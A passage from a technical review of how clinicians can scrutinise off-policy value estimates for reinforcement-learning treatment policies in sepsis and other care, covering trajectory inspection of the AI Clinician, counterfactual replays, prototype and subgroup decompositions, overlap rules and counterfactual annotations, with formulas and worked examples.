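Half of the model's 40-point gain therefore comes from preventing every death and the other half from shorter stays. The researchers rewarded only survival, but because of discounting, survivors who leave sooner earn a larger reward. By their formula, a survivor who leaves after seven steps scores 70 and one who leaves after 13 scores 51. This arithmetic makes a value of 70 easy to reject. A value of 45 would be harder to reject because it is below the 51-point maximum for a 13-step stay, yet it would still mean cutting mortality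 from 21% to about 6%.

Some of the optimism arises because researchers use one model both to choose a policy and to score it. The learning algorithm picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome in each state, so it tends to pick treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. Scoring the policy with the same model repeats those errors. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of learned patient simulators, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias in this way.

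*EHR-MPC* tries to separate using a model to plan treatment from using it to score the plan. The model was trained on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients at eight hospitals, and the planner chooses drugs by simulating their effects. To check that the planner was not simply exploiting the model's errors, the researchers planned with a version saved after 40% of training and scored the result with a later version. The planner still outperformed the clinicians' policy, and the researchers conclude that this rules out exploitation of the model's errors. That conclusion is too strong, because both versions were trained on the same records and would share any bias in them.

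In another of the paper's tests, the researchers inserted between one and 20 steroid doses into a simulated day for patients with severe organ failure. Predicted mortality was 38% with one dose, 41% with four and 12% with 20. A clinician could ask whether any real patient received 20 doses in a day, and whether steroids could plausibly prevent two-thirds of deaths. The paper warns that simulated courses may be unreliable for treatments that are rare in the training data.

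### Two patients and their notes

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a way to review such simulations and tried it on the AI Clinician. They rebuilt its model and policy from the published code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. They then looked for patients whose simulated treatment or outcome was surprising. For each selected patient, they compared five roll-outs with the recorded course and the clinical notes, and they used the whole dataset to test the suspicions this raised.

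They looked for surprisingly aggressive treatment by listing the 15 states in which clinicians had chosen the policy's recommendation at most 1% of the time. In the one they examined, most measurements were normal, but the white blood cell count was slightly raised. Clinicians most often gave no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, probably just enough to keep the intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a combination clinicians had chosen 6 times out of 632.

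The patient they selected from this state was recovering from coronary bypass surgery. She had received fluids and a vasopressor about eight hours into her stay, but clinicians had greatly reduced or stopped both by hour 20, when the simulations began. She came off the ventilator without complications, received diuretics to remove excess fluid and went home five days after the operation. Scans had already shown signs of fluid in her lungs, which the policy's extra fluid could have made worse.

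In most of the five simulations, the patient left intensive care while still on a vasopressor, and in two she left within four hours of receiving it. Clinicians would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch for problems before discharge. The simulated blood pressure also hardly changed at the step after the dose, although a vasopressor takes effect within half an hour. The plots show the median vital signs of each cluster, so coarse clustering may explain part of this lack of response.

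Ji and colleagues ran five simulations for each test patient and looked for starting states where the simulated outcomes were much better than the real ones. They chose a man who had collapsed and had fluid around his right lung. Draining more than a litre of the fluid improved his condition, but he also had stage IIIA lung cancer. Twelve days after the recorded trajectory ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards.

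In all five simulations, he received little fluid or vasopressor and was alive after 90 days. Three of the simulated stays ended within 12 hours, compared with an average intensive-care stay of 3.3 days. Ji and colleagues did not find the predicted survival credible, because changing the fluids and vasopressor would have done little to treat his cancer.

When a patient died but survived in every simulation, the mismatch is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. A search for the largest differences will find patients whose deaths were unlikely, even if the model is accurate. If 80% of patients in a state survive, all five simulations from an accurate model would end in survival about a third of the time. The model also does not distinguish between patients in the same state, most of whom presumably did not have lung cancer. The notes are more informative than the mismatch, because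 they show that this patient died of something the state did not record and the policy's treatments could not cure.

### Testing the suspicions on every stay

To find out why simulated stays ended so early, Ji and colleagues ran the model with the clinicians' policy. Both came from the training data, so the simulated stays should have been about as long as the real ones. But too many were still short, which meant that the early endings came from the transition model and not just the learned policy.

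They traced much of the problem to a rule they call *censoring with terminal rewards*. The AI Clinician's data preparation cuts each stay off after 20 steps, then adds a final transition to survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. A patient who was still critically ill at step 20 therefore appears to have left intensive care then. The model doesn't track how long a patient has been in intensive care, so it applies the chance of leaving at every step.

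Suppose 100 patients stay in the same state for 20 steps, and the analyst then cuts their records off. The data contain 2,000 steps from this state, and 100 of them end the stay, so the model gives a 5% chance of ending at each step. In the simulation, 40% of patients leave within the first ten steps, although no real patient did. The average simulated stay is still 20 steps if the simulations run until they end, so a check of average length can miss this difference. Ji and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician's developers had relied on such a check in their 2019 reply to criticism.

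If all 100 patients survive, the real stays are worth 38 with a discount factor of 0.95, and the simulated ones are worth 51. The same rule may therefore explain part of the value of 70 in the 2018 analysis, which also used stays of up to 20 steps. With the AI Clinician's factor of 0.99, the difference is only about one point, and the greater danger is that the learning algorithm can favour treatments leading to states from which the model wrongly predicts immediate discharge.

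Ji and colleagues also checked how often patients who survived had left while on a vasopressor.

| Stays followed by 90-day survival | Ended on any vasopressor | Ended on a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| 8,271 training stays that ended in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 1,714 training stays cut off at 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated stays under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Cut-off stays make leaving on a vasopressor look more common than it is, but at 10.3% they are too few to explain the simulated figure by themselves. The four-hour steps may also contribute, because each step records the highest vasopressor dose, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step still appears to have left on it. The simulated patients were also treated under the learned policy, which gives vasopressors more often than clinicians do. Repeating the comparison with simulations under the clinicians'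 policy, as for length of stay, would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

The high doses may result from small samples. In the heart-surgery patient's state, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the most common one. If the two treatments were equally good, six patients would all survive about 60% of the time. With six survivors out of six, a 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from 54% to 100%, but the learning algorithm uses only the 100%. With 25 possible treatments in each state, a rare one can easily have the best record by chance. The AI Clinician's rule of excluding treatments with fewer than five observations did not prevent this.

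The problem was common. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment least often, which accounted for 26.2% of all training transitions. Clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them and a large dose in 49.

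These checks let other researchers measure faults that had only been impressions from two charts. Ji and colleagues did not retrain the model with the faults corrected, so the study doesn't show how much of the policy's estimated benefit would remain.

Reviewers also need to see the whole simulated course, because a treatment can improve the next few hours and still lead to a worse outcome. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) let language models consult a simulator of sepsis patients before choosing a dose. With the simulator, the doubly robust estimate for Gemini 3 Flash fell from 8.17 to 4.05, although the weighted importance sampling estimate rose slightly. Wu and colleagues found that language models sometimes chose doses that improved the short-term predictions but worsened later outcomes. A clinician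 who saw only the next few simulated hours could make the same mistake.

### Replaying the same patient with different treatment

A roll-out starts from a real patient's state but does not use what happened to the patient afterwards. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposed a simulation that uses this information to estimate how the same patient would have done under the evaluation policy.

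A patient's next state can be written as $S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t)$, where $S_t$ is the current state, $A_t$ is the treatment and $U_t$ stands for all the random factors that affect the patient at that step. The analyst infers which values of $U_t$ are consistent with what happened, holds them fixed, replaces the clinicians' treatments with the policy's and simulates the patient's course again. The simulated course is identical to the recorded one until the treatments first differ, so a reviewer can see where the two courses separate.

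The analyst can then rank patients by how much better or worse they do in the replay. If $\tau$ is a recorded trajectory, $R(\tau)$ its reward and $\tau_{\pi_e}(u)$ its replay under the evaluation policy, then

$$V^{\pi_e}-V^{\pi_b}=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[\mathbb E_{u\mid\tau}\big[R(\tau_{\pi_e}(u))\big]-R(\tau)\Big]$$

The policy's estimated advantage is the average of the differences for individual patients, so the replays can show which patients the claimed improvement comes from. They do not make the overall estimate more accurate, since they use the same transition model.

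Oberst and Sontag tested this on a synthetic sepsis simulator, where they could measure the policy's true value. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and can receive antibiotics, a vasopressor or ventilation. One in five has diabetes, which makes blood glucose less stable. Discharge earns +1 and death −1. They generated 1,000 stays under a nearly optimal policy, removed glucose and diabetes status from the data, and learned a transition model and a new policy from what remained.

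Over 100 repetitions, the original policy scored 0.31 on average. The transition model estimated the new policy's value at 0.81, but the true value was −0.27. Even when the model had access to glucose and diabetes, it estimated 0.58 for a policy worth −0.19, so the hidden variables were not the only cause of the overestimate. The extra variables increased the number of states from 144 to 1,440, which left fewer observations for each. Treatments that nobody had tried can't explain the overestimates either, because the researchers had assumed that these always led to death.

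The average over the replays was about as optimistic as the model's ordinary estimate, but the individual replays helped explain the optimism. About 10% of the patients died in the data but went home in most of their replays. For one of them, the new policy stopped all treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients with three normal vital signs usually go home when treatment stops, and it could not detect when the fourth, glucose, was abnormal.

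This demonstration is useful, but it was easier than a real review because the researchers had created the fault themselves and the simulator's hidden glucose readings stood in for a medical record. Ji and colleagues consider their approach simpler because ordinary roll-outs need no further causal assumptions. They also tried it on real patients.

### Why data cannot confirm the replay

The replay depends on how $U_t$ affects the patient under each treatment. Oberst and Sontag use the *Gumbel-max* model:

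$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\left\{\log P(j\mid S_t,A_t)+g_j\right\}$$

For every possible next state $j$, a random number $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution is added to the log of the state's transition probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. The causal assumption is that the patient would have had the same numbers $g_j$ under a different treatment. To infer them, the analyst can draw many sets and keep those that give the recorded next state the highest total.

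One of Oberst and Sontag's examples shows why data cannot test this assumption. Suppose the probabilities of four next states are known exactly:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment given | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative treatment | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A patient received the first treatment and moved to state 2. Under the alternative treatment, one causal mechanism that matches the table would have moved the same patient to state 3, and another would have moved them to state 4. The Gumbel-max model gives a 77% chance of state 2 and a 23% chance of state 4. Even a very large randomised trial could not show which answer is correct, because no patient can receive both treatments from the same moment. The trial would only measure the table's two rows more precisely.

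Oberst and Sontag justify their choice with a property they call *counterfactual stability*. Under this property, the outcome can change to another state only if the alternative treatment multiplies that state's probability by a larger factor than the recorded state's. In the example, this excludes state 3, which became less likely while the probability of state 2 stayed the same. The assumption is plausible but untestable, and other causal models can also satisfy it.

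Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the full range of answers that the data allow. With no further assumptions, the alternative treatment in the example could have led this patient to state 2, 3 or 4 with any probability from 0 to 100%. They narrow the range by assuming counterfactual stability and a second condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under this second condition, the recorded outcome must be at least as likely in the replay as it ordinarily is under the alternative treatment, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur can be no more likely than it ordinarily is. With both assumptions, the chance of state 2 is between 50% and 100%, and the chance of state 4 is between 0 and 50%.

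The Gumbel-max model can violate the second condition. In one of their examples, it raises the probability of a state from 60% to 65% after a patient could have reached that state but did not.

On the sepsis simulator, Lally and colleagues compared policies for replaying 100 recorded stays, scoring each policy under the least favourable causal model within their bounds. The policies designed with the bounds averaged 1,660, and those designed with the Gumbel-max model averaged −85. This gap was expected, because the researchers had optimised the first group for this worst case. For one stay that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. Still, the comparison shows that a replay in which the patient recovers can depend heavily on the choice of causal model.

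Even these bounds depend on knowing the transition probabilities exactly. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) replace each probability with a confidence interval and look for the fewest treatment changes that would guarantee a better expected outcome. Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough, particularly in a grid-navigation task and an aircraft task. For sepsis, they estimated the intervals from 100,000 simulated stays, about five times as many as in the AI Clinician replication. The outcomes they could guarantee were still slightly worse than with exact probabilities, so real hospital data would probably give wider bounds.

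Both methods also assume no unmeasured confounders, so they would not have accounted for the hidden glucose in Oberst and Sontag's test.

### When a replay stops describing the patient

A replay can also stop depending on what happened to the real patient. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows when this happens in the Gumbel-max model. Suppose that at some step the real patient could have moved only to state A or B, while the simulated patient, after different treatment, can move only to C or D. The real outcome gives information only about the random numbers for A and B, so the simulated patient's next state has the same probabilities as in an ordinary roll-out. The real outcomes can affect the replay again only if the two patients' possible next states overlap at a later step.

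Kazemi and colleagues proposed allowing only replays that can regain this connection within a chosen number of steps. They tested the rule on ten-step stays in the sepsis simulator. For a patient who was alive but not discharged at the end, a limit of three steps still allowed the best possible result. For a patient who had died, they found better outcomes only with a much looser limit, because preventing the death meant changing early treatments and moving far from the recorded course.

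This matters for choosing which charts to review. Oberst and Sontag would show clinicians the patients who died but recover in the replay, and those patients' replays may be the most likely to turn into ordinary roll-outs. The replays return to the ordinary probabilities because of the Gumbel-max assumption. For example, if the recorded transition had a probability of 50% and the simulated patient has a 50% chance of moving to C, the Gumbel-max model keeps that chance at 50%, while the bounds that Lally and colleagues derived in 2025 allow anything from 0 to 100%.

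An analyst could mark on the plot the steps where the possible next states do not overlap. At those steps, a clinician can still judge whether the simulated course is realistic for similar patients, but the recorded outcome no longer helps predict what would have happened to this patient.

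## Summarising a value estimate by groups of similar patients

A clinician can compare a few simulated courses with their charts, but a test set holds hundreds or thousands of patients. Sorting them into a few recognisable groups lets a reviewer understand the whole estimate. Matsson and Johansson (2022), in *Case-based off-policy evaluation using prototype learning*, begin with the problem that a list of importance weights doesn't show what the patients with large weights have in common, which patients never received the treatment that the evaluation policy would choose, or in which situations the policy gains its advantage.

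### Why the weights hide missing overlap

An importance weight depends only on the treatments a patient received. If clinicians never gave a dose to a certain kind of patient, no weight includes the probability of giving them that dose.

Suppose clinicians always give fluids to patients in a certain state, while the evaluation policy gives fluids half the time and a vasopressor the other half. Every patient in that state then has a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full number of patients, and the weighted estimate is the clinicians' survival rate. The usual diagnostics show no problem, even though the data contain no information about giving a vasopressor in this state. The paper's preprint, *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), calls such treatments "non-evaluated actions".

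The average weight of 0.5 suggests a problem, since it should be about 1. But if these patients make up 5% of the cohort and the other weights average 1, the overall average falls only to 0.975, which could be mistaken for chance. A reviewer would notice the gap only by averaging within the right group, and even that average is unreliable over a long stay because the weights vary too much.

A fitted behaviour policy contains more information than the weights because it gives a probability for every treatment, including those that nobody received. At each recorded step, the analyst can look up the estimated probability that clinicians would give the dose the evaluated policy prefers. If the behaviour policy is an ordinary neural network, this produces thousands of probabilities but doesn't describe the patients for whom they are low.

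### Ten patients who stand for the rest

Matsson and Johansson build the behaviour policy around prototypes. A neural network converts each patient's history into a list of numbers, so that similar histories get similar numbers. Training also selects a few such lists as prototypes and ties each one to a real patient's history. For a new patient, the model measures how similar the history is to each prototype and predicts the clinicians' choice from those similarities.

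A reviewer can then open a few charts and, for each one, compare how often clinicians give each dose with how often the evaluation policy would. If the dose the policy would most often give is one that clinicians almost never give to patients like that prototype, overlap is poor for those patients.

For sepsis, the researchers used 10 prototypes and allowed two in each prediction. This restricted model may fit clinicians' choices less closely than an ordinary neural network. Its accuracy alone doesn't show how much that matters, because a model can often predict the most common dose correctly and still be badly wrong about the probability of a rare one, and rare doses produce the largest weights.

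Matsson and Johansson also used a simulator to trace how the error that the prototypes add to the treatment probabilities affects the weights and then the value estimate. The error grew with the length of the stay because the weights are multiplied across steps. If the model understates the probability of one patient's treatments by 5% at every step, that patient's weight is about 5% too large after one step and nearly twice the correct size after 13. Weighted importance sampling would cancel this error among stays of equal length if it were the same for every patient, so the harm comes from fitting some patients worse than others.

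### Dividing the value among the groups

To find which situations give a policy its advantage, the analyst assigns each patient to the most similar prototype at some step $t$ and splits the estimate:

$$\hat V^{\pi}=\sum_{j}\hat p_{\pi}(J_t=j)\;\hat V_t(\pi\mid J_t=j)$$

Here $J_t$ is the prototype that the patient most resembles at step $t$. With weighted importance sampling, the two terms for group $j$ are

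$$\hat p_{\pi}(J_t=j)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,J_t^{(i)}=j}w_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \hat V_t(\pi\mid J_t=j)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,J_t^{(i)}=j}w_iR_i}{\sum_{i:\,J_t^{(i)}=j}w_i}$$

The left term is the group's share of the total weight, and the right term is the weighted average outcome of its patients. Their product is the group's contribution. The split is exact as long as every patient belongs to one group, so patients who have left by step $t$ need a group of their own.

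A policy can appear better because patients in some group do better or because the weights favour a healthier group. In this made-up example, the policy never gives fluids or vasopressors:

| Group at admission | Share of patients | Survival under clinicians | Share of weight, no-drug policy | Estimated survival, no-drug policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Low blood pressure | 30% | 80% | 5% | 70% |
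| Severe shock | 10% | 50% | 0% | No estimate |
| All patients | 100% | 86% | 100% | 94% |

The policy seems to save about eight more patients in a hundred, although it does no better than clinicians in any group. The whole gain comes from the change in each group's share of patients. At admission this change must be an artefact, because a treatment policy cannot affect who arrives. At later steps the change can be real, because effective treatment moves patients into healthier groups.

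The analyst can correct the example by using each group's real share of patients. The stable and low-pressure groups then contribute 57 and 21 percentage points, and the patients in severe shock contribute between 0 and 10. The estimate becomes a range from 78% to 88%, which includes the clinicians' 86%. Most clinicians would expect the true value to be near the bottom of the range, since they would not expect untreated patients in severe shock to do well.

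In Matsson and Johansson's sepsis analysis, both the AI Clinician and a policy of giving no drugs appeared to do better than clinicians. Few doctors would believe that giving no drugs is better, and the 2018 analysis had already traced a similar result to weights that favoured less sick patients. This also casts doubt on the AI Clinician's estimate, which came from the same data and method.

In *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation*, a poster on the same work, Matsson evaluated a policy that follows the AI Clinician in the first step and the clinicians after that, which reduces the variance. When the estimate was divided among the prototypes, it showed no type of patient benefiting greatly from the AI Clinician's treatment at the onset of sepsis. If the AI Clinician's overall advantage is real, it must therefore come mostly from later doses. Estimating the value of those doses requires the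 long products of probabilities that make the weights unreliable.

### When one odd patient drives a group

A prototype shows a reviewer what is typical of a group, but the patient who most affects the estimate may be unusual. Suppose 200 patients resemble the same prototype. One survived and has a weight of 900. The other 199 have weights that add up to 100 and a weighted survival rate of 60%. The group's estimated survival is then 96%. The prototype is almost certainly more like the 199 than the one, so a clinician who reads its chart might conclude that the policy saves patients like this, even though the estimate depends mostly on a different kind of patient.

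The decomposition would even make the number look more trustworthy by attaching it to a recognisable kind of patient. Reporting each group's effective sample size, about 1.2 here, would reveal the problem. Printing the chart of the patient with the largest weight next to the prototype's chart would also help the clinician judge whether the two belong together.

Matsson and Johansson did not report a test of their prototypes with clinicians.

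### Groups with similar estimated benefit

Prototypes group patients by how clinicians treat them. *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for groups that the new policy would help or harm. A clinician reads a short decision tree that divides patients by their condition at admission and gives an estimated gain or loss at the end of each branch.

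The algorithm grows the tree by choosing splits that minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\hat T_i^2+\frac2N\sum_i\hat U_i+\frac CN\sum_i\max\!\left(0,\;\alpha-\big(|\hat T_i|-c\sqrt{\hat U_i}\big)\right)$$

where $\hat T_i$ is the estimated effect in patient $i$'s group and $\hat U_i$ is an upper bound on its variance. The first term rewards groups with large effects in either direction, and the second penalises uncertainty. The last term penalises groups whose effect, after a deduction for uncertainty, is smaller than $\alpha$, the smallest change that a clinician would consider important. The constants $c$ and $C$ set the size of the deduction and of the penalty.

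Estimating the variance directly from a few dominant weights is itself unreliable, so the researchers derived a bound from the effective sample size:

$$\hat U=\|g\|_\infty^2\left(\frac1{\text{ESS}}-\frac1n\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients in the group and $\|g\|_\infty$ is the largest possible total reward. In a sepsis simulator with 13 steps, the full method found four groups, while a version without the bound and the last penalty found 26 on average. The evaluation policy in this simulator was better than the behaviour policy on average but worse for patients with diabetes, and the method found this group.

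On MIMIC-III, the policy's estimated value was 65.33 overall, 2.43 points above the clinicians' 62.9. The clinicians' value matches the cohort's 18.4% mortality only if survival counts as +100 and death as −100. On that scale, 2.43 points means about 1.2 fewer deaths per hundred patients, though Keramati and colleagues describe the difference itself as an increase in the chance of survival. The method divided the patients into five groups, two of which would probably gain nothing or be worse off under the policy.

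A reviewer should investigate those two groups further. The effective sample size for the whole cohort was 146.8, for which the researchers' bound allows a standard deviation of up to about 8 points, more than three times the estimated gain. Keramati and colleagues also point out that noise enters twice, because importance sampling helps choose the groups and is then used to estimate their effects. They use separate patients for the two stages, so chance differences that influence the choice of groups don't also inflate the estimated effects, but both stages are still noisy. In this experiment they also set the minimum important effect to zero, so no clinician's threshold influenced the groups.

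The policy is labelled "AI Clinician" in the results, but the researchers built it by imitating clinicians' choices among similar patients, measuring similarity with only 12 of the 44 recorded variables. They kept it close to clinical practice to avoid a very small effective sample size.

In a further test, the policy gave vasopressors more often than clinicians do. The three groups with negative estimated effects all consisted of patients with a SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) above 1. In a discussion, an intensivist agreed that more aggressive vasopressor use was riskier for sicker patients, but this was not a controlled test, and confounding by severity could produce the same pattern. A score above 1 is also a weak sign of high risk in sepsis, since the usual definition requires a rise of at least two points.

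The preprint, *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, lists further limits. The tree chooses one split at a time, so it may miss a better combination of splits. It also groups patients only by their initial state, so two patients who look alike at admission stay in the same group even if they later respond differently to fluids.

Searching for groups with a large benefit becomes riskier when there are several policies to choose from. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) divides patients so as to maximise the gap between the best candidate policy in each group and current practice. If three candidates are all only as good as the clinicians, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-looking candidate in a group will appear on average 4.2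 points better than the clinicians.

Forming groups without looking at treatment effects reduces this temptation. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) studies such groups in health records and warns that ranking them by estimated benefit alone can still lead to unstable decisions. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that poor overlap can leave a group's apparent benefit weakly identified. Even a stable ranking may therefore rest on little evidence.

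### Rules for where a comparison is possible

Before asking who benefits, a clinician may want to know for whom the data can answer at all. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, describe those patients with short logical rules, much like the eligibility criteria of a clinical trial. For a treatment policy, the rules approximate the region

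$$\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\pi_e)=\left\{s:\;\pi_b(a\mid s)>\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } a \text{ with } \pi_e(a\mid s)>0\right\}$$

In words, clinicians must give every treatment that the policy might choose with a probability above ε. A common rule of thumb is 0.1.

A fitted model will produce this probability even for a kind of patient who never appears in the data, so the algorithm, OverRule, first learns rules that separate real patients from artificial ones with randomly generated characteristics. These rules exclude combinations of characteristics that barely occur in the data. OverRule then estimates the treatment probabilities and learns a second set of rules that describe the patients for whom these probabilities are high enough.

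The researchers tested the method on patients who received opioids after surgery, comparing high doses with lower ones. The rules placed 27% of patients in the overlap region. One rule covered everyone who had musculoskeletal surgery, and another covered men over 44 who had cardiovascular surgery but no urinary or genital procedure. The rules matched the more complex model they approximated with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, which is the average of the accuracy inside and outside the region.

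Two surgeons and a fourth-year medical student then discussed the results. They had to describe what they expected before they saw any rules, which is a better test than asking whether the rules seem reasonable. Most of what they expected appeared in the rules. The split by urinary procedures surprised them until they learned that hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures. The student suggested that a catheter might indicate a more severe cardiovascular operation. They struggled with a version of the rules that described patients outside the region, because it contained too many double negatives.

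The researchers applied OverRule to the records of 65,000 patients to examine a policy that follows prescribing guidelines for urinary tract infections. An infectious disease specialist confirmed that the rules mainly picked out outpatients and uncomplicated inpatient cases, where doctors apply the guidelines in practice. These discussions tested whether the rules made clinical sense, but nobody asked the participants to judge a value estimate.

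The simpler rules are somewhat less accurate than the underlying model. On data from a job-training programme, where the researchers had a good approximation to the true overlap region, balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 for the model to 0.88 for the rules. The share of people outside the region who were wrongly included rose from 10% to 15%. For a treatment policy, this is the more dangerous kind of error, because clinicians may believe that the data support a recommendation when they don't.

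The rules also describe a single decision, but an intensive-care stay involves many. If 95% of patients are inside the region at each of 13 steps, and the steps are independent, only about half stay inside throughout. The weights can become very unequal even among those patients.

Softening a policy can also make the definition impossible to meet. The AI Clinician's softened version gives all 25 treatments some probability, so clinicians would have to give each one more than 10% of the time, and those probabilities would add up to more than 1. The analyst should apply the rules to the treatments that the policy recommends before softening.

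### Trees that describe what clinicians do

Matsson and colleagues (2025) describe the behaviour policy with decision trees. A clinician answers yes-or-no questions about a patient to reach a group of similar patients, called a leaf, and reads how often that group received each treatment. If the evaluation policy prefers a treatment that is rare in that leaf, the clinician can see that overlap is poor there.

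An ordinary decision tree can contain many redundant splits. Patients with a chronic disease usually stay on the same treatment, so a tree for rheumatoid arthritis first splits them by their previous drug and then repeats similar splits on every branch. The researchers instead used one tree to predict whether a patient will switch treatment and another to predict which treatment a switching patient will get. If $p_s$ is the probability of a switch, the combined model gives the previous treatment a probability of $1-p_s$ and divides $p_s$ among the others. A third tree predicts the first treatment, when the patient has no previous one.

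For arthritis, this structure predicted treatment better than a recurrent network, a neural network that reads a patient's history step by step. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the trees scored 94.9 and the network 91.8. For sepsis, the trees scored 86.8 and the network 88.1, perhaps because intensive-care staff adjust doses continuously rather than first deciding whether to switch. The two models were about equally well calibrated there, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies about equally closely. Calibration matters more for importance weights than a small difference in ranking.

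In the arthritis study, a well-described behaviour policy also helped in evaluating a policy of always choosing the most common treatment. This policy had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for the four reinforcement-learning policies. Its estimated value implied disease activity 1.8 points lower than under current practice, on an index where 10 separates low from moderate activity.

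If the state includes every confounder and the tree is deep enough, differences in treatment within a leaf come from doctors' habits, not from differences between patients. A clinician can check this by comparing two patients in the same leaf who received different treatments and asking whether the doctors had a reason. Matsson and colleagues compared their trees with treatment guidelines and earlier descriptions of practice, but they did not report such a check.

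### Weights built on clinical concepts

Clinicians often reason in categories such as "in shock" or "kidneys failing", which combine several measurements. Majumdar, Teversham and Parbhoo (2024), in *Concept-Driven Off Policy Evaluation*, put such concepts directly into the weights:

$$w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e^{c}(a_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_b^{c}(a_t\mid c_t)}$$

Majumdar and colleagues replace the full state with a concept $c_t$. In their simplest example, the state is a patient's viral load and the concept is whether it exceeds a threshold. A reviewer can see which concepts contribute most to the variance, change or remove one, and recompute the estimate. The researchers prove that these estimators remain unbiased and have lower variance when the concepts are known in advance. When they aren't, an algorithm learns them, partly by looking for concepts that reduce the variance. The researchers found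 that both known and learned concepts improved the estimates in synthetic and real data. They interpreted the learned concepts themselves.

An estimate of this kind can be unbiased only if the concept retains every confounder. Suppose "low blood pressure" covers 100 patients with moderately low pressure, of whom 90% survive, and 100 with very low pressure, of whom 50% survive. A vasopressor does not change survival in either group, and clinicians give it to 20 patients in the first group and 80 in the second.

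With the full state, estimated survival under a policy of always giving the drug is 70%, which is correct. With the single concept, all treated patients have the same weight. Because most of them are severe cases, the estimate falls to 58%, while the estimate for never giving the drug rises to 82%. The effective sample size rises from 64 to 100, so an algorithm that selects concepts for low variance could choose the one that gives the wrong answer.

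Prototypes and tree leaves carry the same risk when the analyst uses them to calculate the weights. The analyst can avoid this risk by calculating the weights with the most detailed behaviour policy that the data support, then using the groups only to divide the finished estimate. The decomposition formula works for any weights. In this example, dividing the estimate by concept would leave it at 70%, and a clinician who thought "low blood pressure" was too broad could split that group without changing the total.

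## Putting clinicians' judgments into the estimate

When a clinician rejects an influential transition, the analyst has to decide what to put in its place. In the earlier four-patient example, removing the lone next step meant the value could be anywhere from 0.5625 to 0.8125, depending on what the analyst assumed about the fourth patient. A clinician could settle this by estimating how that patient would have done. If the clinician expected a reward of 0.6, the value would be 0.7125. Researchers call this kind of estimate a *counterfactual annotation* because it describes what would have followed a treatment that the patient did not receive.

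### An annotation is not a new patient

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows that adding an annotation to the data as another patient, the obvious way to use it, biases the value estimate even if the annotation is correct.

Their example has two equally common states and two treatments. In clinical terms, patients in the mild state all survive (reward 1) and patients in the severe state all die (reward 0), whichever treatment they get, so every policy has a value of 1/2. The data contain one patient in each state, and clinicians gave both fluids. The evaluation policy would give the mild patient a vasopressor and the severe patient fluids. Since nobody received a vasopressor, a clinician judges what would have happened and says the mild patient would have survived on it.

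With this answer entered as a third patient, the data contain two mild patients, one on each treatment. The estimated behaviour policy in the mild state becomes half fluids and half vasopressor, so the mild patient on fluids gets a weight of 0, the invented one a weight of 2 and the severe patient a weight of 1:

$$\hat V=\tfrac13\,(0\times1+2\times1+1\times0)=\tfrac23$$

The estimate is too high because mild patients now make up two-thirds of the data instead of half. The same thing would happen in a hospital dataset if clinicians annotated some kinds of patient more often than others, for instance because those patients' outcomes are easier to predict.

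### Splitting each patient's weight

Tang and Wiens keep the mix of patients fixed by giving every patient a total weight of 1 and dividing it between the recorded outcome and the annotations. Let $w_i^a$ be the share of patient $i$'s weight that goes to treatment $a$, which is 0 if the treatment has neither an outcome nor an annotation for that patient.

The behaviour policy then has to change too, because the data now contain information about treatments that clinicians did not give. Write $\bar W(a\mid s,a')$ for the average share that goes to treatment $a$ among patients in state $s$ who received treatment $a'$. The new behaviour policy is

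$$\pi_b^+(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\pi_b(a'\mid s)\,\bar W(a\mid s,a')$$

and the one-step estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_a w_i^a\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s_i)}{\pi_b^+(a\mid s_i)}\,c_i^a$$

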